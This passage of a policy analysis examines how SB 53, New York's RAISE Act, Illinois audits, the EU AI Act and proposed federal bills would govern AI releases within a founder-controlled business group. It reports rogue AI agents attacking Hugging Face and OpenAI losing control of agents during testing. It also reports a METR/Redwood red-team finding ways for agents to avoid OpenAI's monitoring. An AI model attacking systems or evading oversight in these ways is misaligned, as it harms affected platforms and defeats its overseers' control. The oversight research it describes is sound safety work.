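Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved. Deploying a model means making it available to a "third party" for use or combination with other software. The act doesn't define "third party", so it isn't clear whether the founder's carmaker counts as one.

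If the carmaker is a third party, the developer has to publish its report before or when it hands over the model. If it isn't, the carmaker's early use might count as the developer's internal use. The developer would then send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months, and the public might learn nothing until the model reached drivers.

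The December release would need a public report either way, because the social network's users are clearly third parties. The carmaker's later decisions are a bigger problem. The model might only answer drivers' questions at first, and six months later the carmaker might let it change the car's route and speed. SB 53 doesn't require a new report for that change if the developer hasn't substantially modified the model.

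The law also covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Grok's sexualised images would fall far short of this definition, as would a crash that killed four people because a chatbot distracted the driver.

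Unlike most of the law on affiliate deals, SB 53 is about harm to the public, even if it covers little of that harm. It doesn't count falls in share prices as damage.

### Reporting incidents and protecting the people who warn about them

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

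California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

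California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

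These older laws may be more useful against a business group than SB 53. The attorney general wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, and SB 53 gives the state no such power over a developer's testing or releases. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names both OpenAI's operating company and the foundation that controls it. If the court accepts this, a state could sue a founder's holding company along with the developer. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI did anything unlawful, and the suit was filed four months after an attack, too late to prevent it.

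SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowers. A developer can't punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can also order temporary protection while a case continues.

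The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. A software engineer who finds a dangerous flaw while working on something else might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

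Engineers at the carmaker have less legal protection than the developer's risk staff. The carmaker didn't train the model, so SB 53 doesn't stop it from firing an engineer who warns that the model is unsafe in a car. The general law might not protect the engineer either, since a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

Large developers must also give their risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A founder who runs the company would see each concern unless the employee had accused him of wrongdoing. The other directors would still receive it, but a founder like Musk could dismiss them.

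### What New York and Illinois will add

New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of framework and transparency report as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The 72 hours start when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so they can't delay the deadline by avoiding a formal conclusion. But the two laws define an incident the same way, so the Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't have qualified in New York either.

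A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting rules. Large developers will each pay a share of the office's costs that the department sets, but the state will hire the staff. This arrangement is closer to bank supervision than anything in SB 53.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York from January unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The office that receives these statements has no stated power to reject one because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

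The statement must name some of the developer's owners, which could help regulators see who controls a group. If the parent company is private, the developer must name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the parent is listed on a stock exchange, the developer only has to name holders of 50% or more.

That threshold could miss the people it should identify. Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX's shares but has about 82% of the votes, so he might not appear if New York measures ownership by shares. A founder who controlled a listed group while owning 12.5% of the developer would be even easier to miss. The office could fix this by asking who can choose the directors.

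A developer also has to renew its statement when it transfers ownership of a model. This requirement would reveal a sale to the carmaker but not a licence, which is more likely.

Under the RAISE Act, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which leaves room for a group's companies to blame one another. In the invented group, the developer could blame the carmaker for connecting the model to the car's controls, and the carmaker could blame the model. Injured people can't sue under the act, but they may have claims under other laws.

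Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor can read unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required similar audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

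The auditor checks whether the developer kept its own promises, so an audit should catch a promised test that the developer never ran, but is less likely to catch a framework that never required the right test. The developer also hires the auditor and can look for another one the following year.

### The case for starting with transparency

State legislators had reasons not to give anyone a veto over releases. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A test that legislators wrote into law in 2025 might have been useless by the end of 2026.

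*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes a related argument for SB 53. Companies know most about their models, so they design the safety measures, while the government checks their claims and collects evidence for better laws. But the paper also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

Transparency works best when readers can act on the information. If the founder's carmaker can't refuse the model, a worrying report from the developer would still inform regulators and journalists, but the law would lose one of its main effects on the developer's behaviour.

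### Which group company is responsible under EU law

The EU AI Act places the main duties for a model on its "provider", the company that develops or commissions the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. In the invented release, the provider is the AI developer. The carmaker and the social network would be providers of the AI systems they build with the model if they sell or offer those systems under their own brands.

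Under the rules, a model can be on the market even if nobody pays for it, and companies in the same group get no general exemption. Tesla's policy on related-party transactions is weaker on this point, because a free copy of Grok might never have come before the audit committee. A developer also can't avoid the rules by calling a model internal if people outside the company depend on it for a product.

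An affiliate that heavily modifies the model can become its provider too. The Commission's guidance suggests a threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A carmaker that gave the model a little extra training on traffic questions would stay below this threshold, so the developer would remain responsible for the underlying model.

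The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. In July 2025, xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security, but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks (a board committee, for example), who manages them, and who checks that the process works. But a founder who controls the company can still choose the committee and the managers.

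The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter than California law about outside evaluation. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to a model already known to be safe enough or they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search. California only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators. Good evaluators are scarce, so the code's exceptions are reasonable, but a founder in a hurry would be tempted to use them.

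The code also deals better with an affiliate that finds a new use for an old model. A developer has to update its safety report if the model's use, or the products built on it, change materially in a way that undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Letting the model control a car's speed might be such a change. However, the developer decides whether it must update the report, at least at first, and the founder who wants the new feature also controls the developer.

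The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a release does not need the Commission's prior approval, so the founder could still launch within a week.

A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. If the Commission could count a whole group's turnover of €5.4 billion, the limit would be €162 million. A founder with several companies would therefore have a strong reason to argue that only the developer's turnover counts.

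The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and doesn't appear to have fined a developer under them yet. Its separate investigation into Grok on X had produced no decision after ten months, so a first fine could take a while. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three American proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models, as the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. None had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

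The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but the founder wouldn't know in advance exactly what his developer had to prove. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This would change the hypothetical release most, because meeting the founder's one-week deadline would depend on someone he couldn't dismiss.

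The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028.

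The effect of an approval requirement on a business group would depend a lot on what counts as a release. If the government approved a model once, for the group's social network, the group's carmaker might be free to use it later in a way nobody had tested. Congress could require a new approval when an affiliate gives a model important new powers, but requiring one for every small feature would overwhelm the regulator. Congress would also have to decide whether the parent company must pay victims when the developer can't.

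### What outside testers can see and do

Until such a bill passes, government testers mostly rely on developers' cooperation. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release under voluntary agreements, and neither can order a developer to delay a release.

The car is partly an exception, because American vehicle regulators can order a recall if a feature makes cars unsafe, whoever made its software. They would normally do so after the feature's launch, and they have no comparable power over a model on a social network.

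Investigators with legal powers can also struggle to get information. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If the allegation is true, it is a good argument for giving testers access before anything goes wrong.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Musk agreed with Amodei's warning about the pace of AI, but they report no promise of access from him.

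*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report published in October by the evaluation group METR, shows what outside evaluators can achieve with deep access. It describes three weeks of testing by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The evaluators improved safety without any power to stop OpenAI, but this depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on their findings.

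Neither promise gave evaluators that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that no leading developer had yet explained who outside the company could stop anything. Permanent access is also limited in a business group, because an evaluator with an employee's access at the developer might see every test of the model but not the carmaker's records of how it behaved on the road. The promise would have to cover every affiliate that used the model.

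### A named decision-maker and a supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something stronger, starting with a written record of every consequential decision. The record would name the person who made the decision, the people who supplied evidence and anyone who challenged it. It would also state whether the company could still reverse the decision. The company would write most of this down before acting, so that it couldn't invent a debate afterwards, and would add what happened later.

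An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary without the challengers' names. After a serious failure, a public review would judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Someone could defend a decision that turned out badly if they had considered the warning and answered it in writing, but not if they had ignored it.

Companies that use AI would keep these records too. In the hypothetical release, the developer would name the person who approved the model, and the carmaker would name the person who approved its use in cars. If the founder's name appeared on both records, outsiders would at least know that nobody else had taken responsibility.

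The challenger's pay and promotion are not supposed to depend on the decision. In a founder-controlled group, a good challenger would probably have to come from outside the group or hold a job the founder couldn't end alone.

The second proposal would place a team of outside supervisors inside the developer. They would have the same access as employees, and a pooled fund would pay them so the developer couldn't cut their salaries. They would take any concern to a named manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

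At the end of this process, a supervisor could stop a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment

An emergency stop would be brief, only the independent body could extend it, and the developer could appeal quickly. In a business group, the supervisor should also be able to stop an affiliate from giving a model important new powers, because the carmaker might adopt a model that the developer had already released.

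Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. After a year, the developer will have built three models and the team will have finished checking one. A longer check isn't necessarily a better one, but outsiders could take a growing backlog as a warning that the founder was making decisions before anyone knew enough. Developers would also publish in advance what the checkers had to finish before the next model could go ahead.

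Developers could start publishing records and timings immediately, without waiting for competitors. The power to stop a release would come later, first through a contract that took effect once enough developers had signed, and eventually through law. This order makes it easier to begin, but in a business group, a founder who disliked a stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to an affiliate that hadn't signed, much as Google ended DeepMind's health review panel by moving the health team. The contract would have to bind the parent company and everything it controls.

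### Cost, secrecy, expertise and capture

Supervision has fixed costs, which a large group can bear more easily than a small developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest lighter rules for less capable models and shared services for smaller companies. Unnecessary delays may cost more than the supervisors' salaries, and they keep useful products from users. The supervisor would therefore need to publish what evidence it requires before ordering a stop.

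Developers also have legitimate secrets. A detailed safety record could help criminals find a model's weaknesses or reveal to competitors how the company trained it. Keeping the evidence with the supervisor and publishing a summary is a sensible compromise, as long as the company has to give a reason and an end date for anything it withholds from the summary. Military work is harder to oversee this way. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and the Pentagon might not want outside supervisors to have access to its classified version of Grok.

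A supervisor would also depend on the developer for some of its knowledge, because the people who understand a new model best are usually those who built it. Few outsiders could quickly judge whether the builders' explanation was right. GSA's tests of Grok and METR's work at OpenAI suggest that small outside teams can still find important problems. But approving a release is closer to deciding that a model has no serious flaws, which is harder than finding a flaw in three weeks.

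Capture, in which supervisors come to serve the companies they oversee, may be the hardest problem to solve. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and the auditor approved accounts that hid the company's true condition. American regulators let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Swiss regulators used many of their powers over Credit Suisse, but never the strongest one, and the bank still collapsed in 2023.

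Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit each contributor to 20% of the money for the independent body that judges developers' answers. The limit needs to cover all companies in a group combined, like the American limit on a bank's loans to all its affiliates. Otherwise, three contributors belonging to the same founder could provide 60% of the money. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted their proposals.

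Even well-funded supervisors may hope for a job at a developer. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, one contributor to the report had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another contributor had joined the California office that receives incident reports. There is no sign that these moves affected the report, and a regulator benefits from hiring people who know the subject. To reduce the temptation, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a supervisor can join the developer. For xAI's supervisors, it would have to cover Tesla and Neuralink as well. A longer waiting period would also make fewer experts want to become supervisors.
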